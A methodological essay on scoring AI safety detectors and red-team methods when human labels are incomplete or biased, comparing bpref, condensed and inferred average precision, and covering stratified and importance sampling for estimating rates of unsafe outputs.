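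The tie on the Chinese data also makes bpref look better than it is. Ten of its 39 significant differences on the smaller set of judgments did not appear when Sakai and Kando used all the judgments, so those ten would have misled anyone who relied on the smaller set.

Sakai and Kando also used Kendall's tau to compare rankings of 30 runs from each set. The condensed measures were consistently among the most stable as they removed judgments. Bpref did well on TREC 2004 but otherwise fell between the condensed measures and ordinary average precision, whose rankings became very unstable.

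These results come from experiments that removed judgments at random. Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, found that condensed measures lose their general advantage over ordinary ones when judgments are biased, though condensed average precision still generally beats bpref.

### Choosing a measure when unsafe outputs are few

The criticism that bpref barely penalises errors at the top of a ranking is most convincing for topics with many relevant items. Suppose a detector ranks a judged safe output first and an unsafe one second. The unsafe output's contribution to bpref, before dividing by *R*, depends on how many unsafe outputs the reviewers found.

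| Judged unsafe outputs | Condensed average precision | Bpref |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 95 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The mistake barely lowers bpref when there are 95 unsafe outputs, roughly the average number of relevant documents in TREC-8. When there is only one unsafe output, the mistake lowers bpref more than it lowers average precision.

Bpref has a different weakness when there are few unsafe outputs. If there are six, any of them scores 0 once six judged safe outputs rank above it, whether it is seventh in the condensed list or three-hundredth. A detector that narrowly misses the top can get the same score as one that puts the unsafe outputs at the bottom. This may help explain why bpref separated fewer pairs at 10% of the judgments, when a topic that started with 60 relevant documents had only six left.

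Dividing by *N* instead of *R* would remove that cut-off. The score would then be the share of unsafe–safe pairs that the run puts in the right order, which is 0.6 in the worked example. For a detector that ranks every output, this share equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a common score for classifiers.

But *N* is usually large, so errors at the top lower the score even less. With 240 judged safe outputs, a detector could rank five of them above every unsafe output and still score 0.98. Sakai and Kando report that this version performed very poorly in earlier experiments. Testers who publish only an AUC for a detector have the same problem.

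For safety results, condensed average precision seems the better main score, with bpref reported alongside it. Both use the same labels, so adding bpref requires no additional reading. If the two scores rank the detectors differently, testers should look at where the judged safe outputs fall in each list before deciding which detector is better.

Neither measure accounts for how severe an unsafe output is. If reviewers grade severity, testers can apply normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) to the condensed list. nDCG assigns each output a value based on its grade, divides that value by log₂(rank + 1), and compares the total with that of an ideal ranking. An output worth 3 points contributes 3 at rank 1 but only 1 at rank 7.

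Using grades may not help to separate detectors when labels are scarce. With 10% of the judgments, condensed nDCG separated 60 of the 120 pairs in the TREC 2003 data, compared with 63 for condensed average precision, which does not use grades. Still, a developer might prefer condensed nDCG because it rewards a detector for ranking the worst outputs first.

Researchers still use bpref in 2026 for collections with few judgments. Ku and Chen (2026), in *Structure-Preserving Graph Contrastive Learning for Mathematical Information Retrieval*, used it to evaluate a system that searches for mathematical formulas. The system learns from altered copies of formulas. Ku and Chen altered them by swapping variables and numbers, and compared this method with more general ones. People had judged only some of the formulas, on a scale from 0 to 4, so Ku and Chen computed bpref twice, once counting only scores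 of 3 or 4 as relevant and once counting every score above 0.

The choice of threshold affected the comparison. When the system represented formulas by their operations, swapping variables and numbers led 0.58 to 0.55 under the strict rule but tied with the best general method at 0.70 under the loose one. The threshold could also affect comparisons in safety tests that grade severity, so testers should fix it in advance and report results under a stricter and a looser version, as with the rule for merging duplicates.

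## Testing whether the robustness holds for red-team results

The 2004 experiment deleted labels at random, but safety testers rarely have a random set of labels. Reviewers usually read an output because a classifier flagged it, a red-teamer submitted it or a user complained about it. All three are more likely if the output is unsafe.

Such labels may not meet the sufficient condition that Buckley and Voorhees gave for bpref, which is that at any given rank in a system's list, people must be equally likely to have judged a relevant item and a non-relevant one. Judges can read everything in the top 100 and very little below it, as long as relevance doesn't affect which items they judge at a given rank.

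Buckley and Voorhees thought this reasonable for a system that retrieves documents for the same reasons as the systems that filled the pool. A good but very different system might retrieve more non-relevant documents that nobody had judged. They doubted this would matter much in practice, because bpref agreed closely with MAP across all 124 TREC-8 runs in their experiment, even though only 70 of those runs had contributed to the pool.

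Even an ordinary pool meets the condition only for the top of each contributing run, where judges read everything. Further down, an item has a label only if some other run ranked it highly, which happens more often to relevant items. The close agreement with MAP suggests that this much bias has little effect on search rankings. Red-team labels can be much more biased, and the effect on bpref depends on whether they over-represent unsafe outputs in general, over-represent one contributor's finds, or include no unsafe outputs for some topics.

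### When judging depends only on whether an output is unsafe

Suppose that, to save storage, a company keeps its reviewers' labels for every unsafe output but only a random tenth of the safe ones. Two detectors have ranked the same 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are unsafe. The first detector's ranking, run A, places 20 safe outputs above all the unsafe ones, and the second's, run B, places five above them. The table shows each run's score with all the labels and its average score over the samples the company might have kept.

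| Score | A, all labels | B, all labels | A, a tenth of safe labels | B, a tenth of safe labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bpref | 0 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.975 |
| Condensed average precision | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Share of unsafe–safe pairs in the right order | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.995 |

With all the labels, bpref is 1 − 20/20 = 0 for A and 1 − 5/20 = 0.75 for B. With a tenth of the safe labels, the average number of judged safe outputs above each unsafe one falls to 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so bpref rises to 1 − 2/20 = 0.90 and 1 − 0.5/20 = 0.975. B still leads, but by 0.075 instead of 0.75, because bpref still divides by the 20 unsafe outputs while only a tenth as many safe outputs count against each run.

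A smaller lead can be as reliable as a larger one, because the scores also vary less from sample to sample. If the two lists have different safe outputs at the top, A would overtake B by chance in about 7% of samples. If the company had kept a random tenth of the unsafe labels as well, the gap between the expected scores would be much wider, at 0.26 and 0.75, but A would still overtake B in about 7% of samples.

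The smaller lead does matter when testers average over harm categories that have kept different shares of their safe labels. Suppose B leads by 0.75 in one category and A leads by 0.30 in another. With all the labels, B's average is 0.225 higher. If only the first category loses nine-tenths of its safe labels, B's lead there falls to 0.075, and A's average is then about 0.11 higher.

The order of two detectors can even change within one topic, because bpref stops counting safe outputs after the first *R*. Suppose detector P ranks ten of the 20 unsafe outputs first and the other ten below 100 safe ones, while detector Q ranks all 20 just below 12 safe ones. With all the labels, P scores 0.50 and Q scores 0.40. If only a tenth of the safe outputs are labeled, P's last ten unsafe outputs have only about ten judged safe outputs above them, so they score about 0.5 each instead of 0. P's score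 rises to 0.75, but Q's rises to 0.94, so Q now scores higher than P.

The version of bpref that divides by all the judged safe outputs, *N*, avoids both problems. Deleting nine-tenths of the safe labels divides both *n* and *N* by about ten, so their ratio stays the same on average. For run A, it is 20/980 with all the labels and 2/98 with a tenth of them. This version also ranks Q above P both times. As described earlier, its weakness is that mistakes at the top of a list barely affect the score. Here A and B differ by only 0.015, although A puts four times as many safe outputs first.

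Of the ways that real labels go missing, storage rules like this one probably come closest to depending on safety alone. Reviewers who read whatever a classifier flags will also label the safe outputs it flags by mistake. A similar detector will rank the same outputs highly, but a different kind of detector may have few labeled outputs near the top of its list.

### When judging depends on who found the output

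Now suppose that detector A ranks ten of the 20 unsafe outputs first and the other ten last, and detector B swaps the two groups. With all 1,000 outputs judged, both score 0.5. Detector C is bad. It ranks 50 safe outputs first, none of which A or B ranked highly, and then all 20 unsafe ones.

| Outputs judged | bpref of A | bpref of B | bpref of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
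| A's top 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| The top 20 of A and of B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The top 20 of all three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If reviewers read only A's top 20, they find ten unsafe outputs and ten safe ones. A ranks the unsafe ones above the safe ones and scores 1.0. B ranks the same ten unsafe outputs at the bottom of its list and scores 0. It ranked ten other unsafe outputs first, but reviewers never read them. Leaving out unjudged items doesn't correct this, because those ten are among the items left out.

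C gains from the same omission. Nobody has judged the 50 safe outputs at the top of its list, so bpref ignores them and C appears to rank the unsafe outputs perfectly. Adding B's top 20 to the pool corrects the scores of A and B but leaves C with the highest score of the three. Reviewers discover that C's score is too high only when they read C's top 20.

Incomplete judgments can affect red-team methods even more directly, since most of a method's findings have no counterpart in another method's list. Suppose methods X and Y each submit 40 findings, with 20 unsafe ones ranked first and 20 safe ones after them. If people judge all 80, each method scores 20/40 = 0.5. If they judge all of X's findings but only a random half of Y's, they know of 30 unsafe findings, and X scores 20/30 = 0.67 against 10/30 = 0.33 for Y. X then appears twice as good as an equally good method because people judged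 more of its findings, even though they chose Y's at random.

Search researchers have tested this kind of bias on real runs. In 2009, Sakai tested nine measures while reducing the number of systems that fed the pool and the number of documents taken from them. Condensed measures lost their general advantage under these reductions.

Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues (2023) report more recent figures that indicate the size of the error in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents*. They left out each research group in turn and deleted the labels of documents that only that group's runs had in their top ten. They then scored the left-out runs by nDCG over the top ten results, either removing unjudged documents or counting them as non-relevant, and compared the resulting rankings with those from all the labels.

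| Collection | Labels per topic | Unjudged documents that were relevant | Tau, unjudged counted as non-relevant | Tau, unjudged removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust04 (news) | 1,251 | 4% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| ClueWeb09 (web pages) | 292 | 20% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| ClueWeb12 (web pages) | 232 | 33% | 0.65 | 0.79 |

On the well-judged news collection, removing the unjudged documents and counting them as non-relevant both work. On the two web collections, removing them changes the ranking noticeably (tau below 0.8). Counting them as non-relevant is better on one of these and worse on the other, so neither treatment is a safe default. These results are for nDCG, and bpref might do somewhat better or worse, but it also leaves out the unjudged documents. A safety test with 300 labels per harm category has about as many labels per category as the web collections have per topic.

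Fröbe and colleagues also examined a case in which people later filled in the missing labels: TREC-COVID, a collection TREC built under time pressure during the pandemic. Three neural search systems that had not contributed to its pools were later run on it, and between 17% and 41% of their top ten results had no label. The table shows their nDCG scores before and after people judged those results, with the best run from the first round of TREC-COVID for comparison.

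| System | Unjudged in top ten | Score, unjudged counted as non-relevant | Score, unjudged removed | Score after judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Removing the unjudged results made all three new runs look better than they were. It put TAS-B ahead of the best first-round run, although TAS-B was well behind once people had judged its results. Counting the unjudged results as non-relevant made all three look worse than they were and put ANCE behind the first-round run, although ANCE was really ahead. Each treatment got one of the three comparisons with the first-round run wrong.

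A more cautious option is to give a newcomer a range of scores, from its score if all its unjudged results were non-relevant to its score if they were as relevant as the pool allows. On single ClueWeb12 topics, when the newcomer's range lay entirely above or below another system's score, the implied order was right 99.8% of the time, but this happened in only about 55% of comparisons. Testers can get a rough range for bpref in the same way, by scoring a list twice, once with the unjudged outputs near the top treated as safe and once with them treated as unsafe.

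There is also evidence that the bias can be small. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) tested several labor-saving ways of choosing which documents to judge, using the 58 TREC-8 runs that had not contributed to the pools. The results followed the same pattern as for the pooled runs, and none of the methods reversed a statistically significant difference between two systems. But TREC-8 had unusually deep and varied pools, so this result is more comparable to the first row of the Robust04 table than to the other two. It is weak evidence that the bias would be small in a test with a few hundred labels per category and three or four contributors.

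Safety testers could also correct the labels instead of the score. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) used the existing judgments to build a less biased set automatically. This gave more accurate evaluations than other approaches, including bpref, especially when the human judgments were numerous but heavily biased against some systems. Testers who try this need to avoid the circularity described earlier, in which a detector resembles the model that supplies the labels.

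### Verification bias and other labels missing for a reason

Medical researchers call a version of this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors decide who gets a definitive examination based partly on the screening test they are trying to evaluate.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a screening test and 100 of them have the disease. The test flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors then examine all 170 flagged patients but only a random tenth of the other 830. Of those 83 patients, two are sick and 81 are healthy.

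| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and examined | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged but examined | 2 | 81 |

Among the patients whom doctors examined, the test was positive for 80 of the 82 who were sick, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and negative for only 81 of the 171 who were healthy, an apparent specificity of 47%. Both figures are far from the true values, even though the doctors diagnosed every patient they examined correctly.

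Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example, it amounts to counting each examined patient without a flag ten times, which restores the missing 18 sick people and 729 healthy ones. The correction works only if the disease affects who gets examined solely through facts that the doctors recorded, such as the test result. If doctors also examined unflagged patients who looked ill, without noting why, counting each of them ten times would overstate the number of missed cases.

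A safety team that reads everything its current detector flags, and little else, is in the same position as the doctors. It will overestimate the share of unsafe outputs that the detector catches, and it will underrate a new detector that is good at finding unsafe outputs the current one misses, because few of those have labels.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, are a more extreme example. *Agreement and Disagreement between True and False-Positive Metrics in Recommender Systems Evaluation* (Mena-Maldonado, Cañamares and colleagues, 2020) compared recommendation algorithms on a well-known set of film ratings. For each algorithm's top ten suggestions, it measured the share that users had rated as liked and the share they had rated as disliked. If users had rated every film, the two shares would add to one, and the algorithm with the most liked suggestions would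 have the fewest disliked ones.

On average, users had not rated 83% of the suggestions, and the relationship was reversed. Algorithms that suggested more films known to be liked also tended to suggest more films known to be disliked. Mena-Maldonado and colleagues point out that ratings missing at random would only have weakened the agreement between the two measures. The relationship reversed because more people rate popular films, so an algorithm that suggests them collects both more known likes and more known dislikes.

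Safety testers can look for the same pattern by counting confirmed unsafe and confirmed safe outputs near the top of each list. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 20 unsafe and 30 safe outputs in method X's top 100, and 6 unsafe and 4 safe in method Y's. X has more of both, so it may have more confirmed unsafe outputs only because reviewers read more of its list. Counting only judged outputs puts Y ahead, with 60% unsafe against X's 40%, but that comparison is fair only if reviewers chose outputs from the two lists in the same way.

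Removing the unrated suggestions from the film data also made the two measures agree again. This agreement doesn't show that the bias was gone, because the liked and disliked shares of rated films always add up to one.

### Topics in which no unsafe output is known

Bpref and average precision both divide by *R*, so neither is defined for a topic in which *R* is zero. Organisers of search evaluations usually drop a topic when judges find nothing relevant, since it can't show which search engine is better at finding relevant documents. In a safety test, however, a harm category with no known unsafe outputs may be the best result.

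The 2004 experiment provides no evidence about topics with no judged relevant documents, because Buckley and Voorhees kept at least one for every topic. This rule had a large effect on their smallest sets. With 1% of the judgments, between 78% and 92% of topics had exactly one relevant document, depending on the collection.

Suppose testers run the same red-team methods against two versions of a target model. Against the old version, the methods find five unsafe outputs in each of ten harm categories. Against the new one, they find five in each of two categories and none in the other eight. If the testers drop the empty categories, both versions average five unsafe outputs per category, although the total has fallen from 50 to 10. Dropping them also distorts each method's mean bpref, because the mean then covers only the two categories in which the new version did worst.

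Giving every method the same score, 0 or 1, in the empty categories is not much better. It keeps the methods in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them. An average lead of 0.30 over two categories becomes 0.06 over ten if the other eight are empty.

An empty category may also have unsafe outputs that nobody has read. If a category has six unsafe outputs and reviewers judge a random tenth of all its outputs, the chance that they read none of the six is 0.9^6, or about 53%. With 20 unsafe outputs, the chance is about 12%. Dropping empty categories therefore tends to leave those in which failures are common.

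Biased judging can make this worse. Suppose methods X and Y submit the same unsafe findings in five categories and both score 1.0 there. In five other categories, only X finds anything, so X scores 1.0 and Y scores 0. Over all ten categories, X averages 1.0 and Y averages 0.5. If X had arrived after the judging finished, nobody would know of an unsafe output in the last five categories. The testers would drop those categories, and X and Y would tie at 1.0.

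A category with no unsafe outputs can still show how often a detector raises false alarms. Two detectors may rank unsafe outputs equally well in the other categories, yet one may flag five of 1,000 outputs in a harmless category while the other flags 400. Bpref cannot show that difference. Testers should list the empty categories separately, with the number of outputs people judged in each and the number of false alarms each detector raised.

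### A test that would settle the question

No published study seems to have computed bpref on red-team results, so there is no direct evidence about how far the 2004 findings apply to them. Researchers could test this fairly simply by taking a fully labeled set of outputs, deleting labels in several ways, and checking whether the remaining labels still rank the detectors correctly.

A set with ten harm categories and 1,000 outputs in each would need 10,000 labels, far fewer than the 86,830 judgments for TREC-8. If three reviewers each spent one minute on every output, they would need about 500 hours in total. The share of unsafe outputs should vary between sets. At 2%, a category would have about 20 unsafe outputs, enough to compare detectors. A share of 0.1% is closer to what testers of a well-behaved model will face, but about 37% of categories would then have no unsafe outputs.

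The labels need not all be correct, because the experiment compares the ranking from some of the labels with the ranking from all of them. Buckley and Voorhees likewise treated the TREC judgments as complete. A first version could therefore use the roughly three million answers per model that Angell and colleagues scored with an automated judge, provided that no detector in the experiment is built on that judge. Human labels would still be needed to test whether people's mistakes interact with the missing labels.

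The experiment should include at least 30 detectors if possible. Ten detectors form only 45 pairs, so three swapped pairs lower tau to 0.87. Researchers can easily get many detectors by varying the model, the instructions and the training data, but they should treat closely related detectors as one team.

They could then delete labels in four ways:

| Labels that remain | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|
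| A random 50%, 25%, 10% and 5% of all labels | The 2004 experiment |
| All the unsafe labels and a random tenth of the safe ones | An archive that keeps mainly the failures |
| The pool without the items that only one team contributed | A detector that arrives after the judging |
| Everything that one classifier flagged and a random 1% of the rest | Reviewers who read mostly what a classifier selects |

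The 2004 experiment ensured that each topic kept a relevant document, but the random deletions here should not guarantee that each topic keeps an unsafe output. Buckley and Voorhees describe a single series of shrinking judgment sets for each collection. Repeating the deletion a few hundred times would show how much the result depends on which labels remain. That dependence matters more when a category has six unsafe outputs than when it has 95.

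When deleting by team, researchers need to change the usual leave-out-uniques test, because it deletes only the team's unique relevant items. Keeping the team's unique non-relevant documents in the judgments doesn't affect average precision, which counts unjudged documents as non-relevant anyway, but it does affect bpref. If researchers left out detector C from the earlier example and deleted only its unique unsafe finds, they would delete nothing, and C would correctly keep its score of 0. If C were a real newcomer, its safe outputs would also be unlabeled and it would score 1.0, an error the usual test would miss.

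Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025) use a suitable procedure in *Corpus Subsampling*. They group the runs by team, then leave a team out by removing every document that only that team had in its top ten, whether relevant or not. They measure how far the team's scores move, how its position changes among the systems that did contribute, and what happens when several teams are left out at once. Leaving out several teams is the most realistic case for safety testers, who may want to compare two new detectors using labels that neither helped to collect.

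Fröbe and colleagues also exclude the least effective quarter of the runs, some of which may contain errors. A safety experiment should likewise exclude the least effective quarter of its detectors, or at least report the results with and without them, because very poor detectors inflate tau.

Tau alone could hide a large change in one detector's position, which is the failure that matters most here. Thirty detectors form 435 pairs. If leaving out one team moves the best detector from first place to twentieth and changes nothing else, 19 pairs change order and tau is 1 − 38/435 = 0.91. By the usual rule of thumb, the two rankings are equivalent. Researchers should therefore also report the largest change in position for any left-out detector, along with the gaps between scores before and after each deletion.

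Researchers should run the whole comparison for bpref, bpref-10, condensed and ordinary average precision, and the share of pairs in the right order. For each deletion, they should leave categories that lost their last unsafe label out of the averages and report how many there were. Otherwise, a measure could appear stable only because the difficult categories had disappeared.

A version of this test for red-team methods would use merged findings, and researchers should report the overlap between the methods alongside the results. They should also test unequal judging by deleting a random half of one method's labels and keeping all of the other methods' labels, since the example of X and Y suggests that this is enough to distort the scores.

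Random deletion and deletion by team could well give different results. If rankings stayed stable under random deletion but not under deletion by team, bpref would be suitable for comparing detectors that had all contributed equally to the pool, but people would have to judge any new detector's top outputs before scoring it. If rankings were unstable even under random deletion when categories had only five or six unsafe outputs, the main problem would be too few unsafe labels, and a different measure would probably not solve it.

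## Estimating unsafe rates from sampled judgments

Bpref leaves unjudged outputs out of the score. Testers can instead use the judged outputs to estimate how many of the unjudged ones are unsafe, provided they choose at random which outputs people will read and record each output's chance of selection. They can then also estimate the overall unsafe rate, which bpref cannot provide.

### Weighting labels by the chance of selection

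An item's inclusion probability is the chance that testers choose it for human judgment. If they draw 300 of 9,820 transcripts at random, each has an inclusion probability of about 3%, and each unsafe transcript in the sample counts as 9,820/300, or about 32.7, unsafe transcripts. An unsafe transcript that people were certain to judge, such as one in the pool, counts once.

In general,

estimated number of unsafe items = Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ

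where the sum runs over the judged items, *y*ᵢ is 1 for an unsafe item and 0 for a safe one, and πᵢ is the item's inclusion probability. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. An unsafe item adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased: its average over all the samples that testers might have drawn equals the true number.

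This works only if every item has some chance of selection. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) proves the same result for many ranking scores, including the share of relevant results in the top ten. An estimate of that share can be unbiased even if people judge far fewer than ten results per query. The labels can also be reused for a new system if every relevant item it ranks highly had some chance of selection.

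Outputs that users or red-teamers reported have no known inclusion probability. Testers can put them in a separate group, have people read all of them, count each unsafe one once, and draw the random sample from the rest.

### Inferred average precision

Inverse weights give totals, but testers who compare detectors need a score for a ranking. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, start from the observation that average precision is the expected result of a small random experiment:

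1. Pick a relevant item at random and note its rank, *k*.
2. Pick a rank at random from 1 to *k*.
3. Record 1 if the item at that rank is relevant and 0 if it is not.

Steps 2 and 3 give, on average, the precision at rank *k*, and step 1 averages this over the relevant items. A relevant item that the run did not retrieve counts as 0.

Now suppose people have judged a random sample of the pool. With probability 1/*k*, step 2 picks the relevant item itself. Otherwise it picks one of the *k* − 1 items above. Let *m* of those be in the pool, and let people have judged *r* of the *m* relevant and *s* non-relevant. Items outside the pool count as non-relevant, as usual, and the estimated share of relevant items among the *m* is *r*/(*r* + *s*). The expected precision at rank *k* is then

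(1/*k*) × [1 + *m* × *r*/(*r* + *s*)].

Inferred average precision is the mean of these values over the judged relevant items.

For example, a relevant item might be at rank 10, with six of the nine items above it in the pool. People have judged four of those six and found one relevant and three non-relevant. The estimate is (1 + 6 × 1/4)/10 = 0.25. Counting every unjudged item as non-relevant would give 2/10 = 0.20, and removing the unjudged items would give 2/5 = 0.40.

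Yilmaz and Aslam tested the measure on TREC-8 by keeping random samples of the judgments and comparing each run's score with its MAP computed from all the judgments. The root-mean-square error is the typical distance between the two scores.

| Judgments kept | Tau, bpref-10 | Tau, inferred AP | Error, bpref-10 | Error, inferred AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.070 | 0.019 |
| 10% | 0.876 | 0.885 | 0.148 | 0.027 |
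| 5% | 0.807 | 0.843 | 0.197 | 0.046 |

Inferred average precision ranks the runs slightly better than bpref-10 does. Its error is lower by a much wider margin, but that comparison is less fair because bpref-10 was never meant to estimate average precision. Yilmaz and Aslam redrew any sample that contained no relevant document, so their results, like those from 2004, don't cover empty categories.

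When people have judged nothing above a relevant item, *r*/(*r* + *s*) is 0/0. Yilmaz and Aslam therefore add a small number ε to both *r* and *s*, which sets the estimated share of relevant items to one half. That could be much too high when unsafe outputs are rare. If an unsafe output is at rank 10 and people have judged none of the nine pool items above it, the formula counts 4.5 of them as unsafe and gives a precision of 0.55. Testers can avoid this by judging everything near the top of each detector's list, sampling only further down, and using weighted counts for *r* and *s*.

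### Estimating missed documents in the TREC Legal Track

In a US civil lawsuit, one side can ask the other to hand over all its documents on a subject, so a search that ranks well but misses most of them fails. TREC's Legal Track tested such searches from 2006, and its organisers needed to know how many unread documents were relevant.

Oard, Hedin and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track*, describe a test on 6.9 million documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Each run could return up to 100,000 documents per topic, so the pools held between about 619,000 and 1.6 million. A volunteer, usually a law student, typically judged about 500 of them. A document's inclusion probability depended on the best rank that any run had given it. It was 1 for the top five ranks, and below that

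5/100,000 + *C*/rank, up to a maximum of 1.

The organisers chose *C* for each topic so that the probabilities added up to the number of documents the volunteer could read. It ranged from 1.70 to 4.41. With *C* = 3, the weights are:

| Best rank in any run | Inclusion probability | Documents that one judged document stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.10005 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.00105 | 952 |
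| 100,000 | 0.00008 | 12,500 |

From these samples, Oard and colleagues estimated that the average topic had 82,403 relevant documents in its pool. Lawyers had negotiated a keyword query for each topic, as the two sides in a lawsuit might. On average, these queries found only 24% of the relevant documents, ranging from 0.1% to 88%. Bpref could not have measured this, because most of the missed documents had no label.

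The estimates for single topics were rough. For the 2007 test, TREC published every judgment with its inclusion probability, which was never below 1 in 5,000, so that others could compute their own estimates. It warned that an estimate for one topic might be only as accurate as one based on five randomly chosen documents. Averages over that year's 43 topics were more reliable, but a safety test with five harm categories would have only five estimates to average.

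The organisers still assumed that documents outside the pool were non-relevant. To check this, in 2008 they added 100,000 random documents per topic that no run had returned. They estimated that about 1.3% of the first 20,000 were relevant. If that share held for all of the more than five million documents per topic outside the pools, about 70,000 further relevant documents per topic were missing, nearly as many as in the average pool. But the 1.3% is very uncertain, because an estimate at that depth is only about as accurate as one from judging three to five random documents per topic.

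### A worked example with flagged and unflagged outputs

Safety testers can use a simpler version of this method, called stratified sampling. They divide the outputs into groups and draw a random sample from each.

Suppose a target model has produced 100,000 outputs and a detector has flagged 1,000 of them. People judge 500 of the flagged outputs and 1,000 of the others.

| | Outputs | Judged | Unsafe found | Each one counts as | Estimated unsafe |
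|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 500 | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 41 | | 179 |

The estimated unsafe rate is 0.179%, or 179 outputs. If testers counted every unjudged output as safe, they would report 41 unsafe outputs, or 0.041%. The detector flagged 40 of the 41 unsafe outputs that people found, or 98%, but with the weights applied, it flagged only an estimated 80 of 179, or 45%.

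More than half of the estimate comes from one output. The estimate would have been 80 if the reviewers had found no unsafe output among the 1,000 unflagged ones, and 278 if they had found two. Even if exactly 99 unflagged outputs are unsafe, about 37% of samples would contain none, 37% would contain one, and 26% would contain two or more. A 95% confidence interval for the number of unsafe unflagged outputs runs from about 3 to about 550.

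A labelling mistake has the same effect. If reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 safe outputs as unsafe, they will make about one such mistake in the unflagged sample, and it will add 99 to the estimate. At least two more people should check every output labelled unsafe in that sample, and testers should report the estimate with and without that output.

Testers could avoid relying on a random sample by reporting the lowest and highest unsafe rates consistent with the labels. The lowest is 41 in 100,000 (0.04%), if every unjudged output is safe, and the highest is 98,541 in 100,000 (98.5%), if every unjudged output is unsafe. This range is certain to contain the true rate but is too wide to support any decision. People would have to judge more than 99,000 outputs to bring the upper limit below 1%.

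### Using automated scores to make estimates more precise

The detector in this example improves the estimate only slightly. A plain random sample of 1,500 outputs would have a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) of about 108 unsafe outputs. Dividing the outputs into flagged and unflagged groups reduces this to 99, because the detector missed more than half of the unsafe outputs.

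If the detector had missed only ten, the standard errors would be about 77 for the plain sample and 32 for the divided one. In both cases, the human labels keep the estimate unbiased, so a poor detector only makes it less precise. The earlier correction for an automated judge's errors, by contrast, depends on accurate values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Grouping outputs by score can help more than grouping them by a flag. Suppose 90 of the 99 missed unsafe outputs are among the 9,000 outputs with the next-highest scores and the other nine are among the remaining 90,000. If people judge 500 outputs from each of the three groups, still 1,500 in total, the standard error falls to about 57. Most of the remaining risk is in the lowest group, where about 95% of samples would contain none of the nine unsafe outputs. In the other 5%, each unsafe output found would count as 180.

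Testers can also vary the inclusion probability from item to item. Schnabel and colleagues show that the most precise design selects each item with probability proportional to what it adds to the score. That amount depends on whether the item is relevant, which is unknown before judging, but testers can use an automated score as a guess. Every item should also have a minimum chance of selection, as in the Legal Track. In Schnabel and colleagues' experiments, their designs generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods.

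Another option is to add up the automated scores of all the outputs and then use the human labels to correct the total:

estimated number of unsafe items = Σ *m*ᵢ + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum covers every output and the second only the judged ones. *m*ᵢ is the detector's estimated probability that output *i* is unsafe. If testers use the flags as scores of 1 and 0, the first sum is 1,000. In the second sum, the 460 judged flagged outputs that were safe subtract 920, and the one unsafe output found among the judged unflagged ones adds 99, so the estimate is again 179. Probabilities can give a more precise estimate than flags if they are close to the truth. They do little to reduce the effect of a confident mistake, since an unsafe output with a score near 0 still adds almost 99.

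### Sampling from an altered model

No weighting scheme can reveal unsafe outputs that are not in the set. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, a set with 500 answers to that request will contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

Testers who have access to the model itself can create an altered version that gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from that, and use weights to undo the change. This is called importance sampling. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the target model gives answer *x*, let *q*(*x*) be the probability for the altered version, and let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Then

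probability of a harmful answer = Σ *p*(*x*) *h*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

where the sums run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is an average over the altered version's answers, so testers can estimate it by drawing *k* answers from that version, adding up *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) for the harmful ones, and dividing by *k*. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes, and the product of these gives *p*(*x*) or *q*(*x*).

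Suppose only one possible answer is harmful, and the target model gives it once in 10,000 tries while the altered version gives it once in five. Of 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which is the target model's true rate.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the five models and 313 harmful requests described earlier, which come from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They used a small share of the requests to choose an altered version of each model that often produced harmful answers but otherwise stayed close to the original. They compared the results with estimates from the 10,000 direct samples per request. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500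 samples.

More sampling had reversed the ranking of two of these models, so the savings could matter to anyone choosing between models. But the reference values are less reliable for the rarest harmful answers. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, about 37% of sets of 10,000 direct samples contain no harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful direct samples from the comparison.

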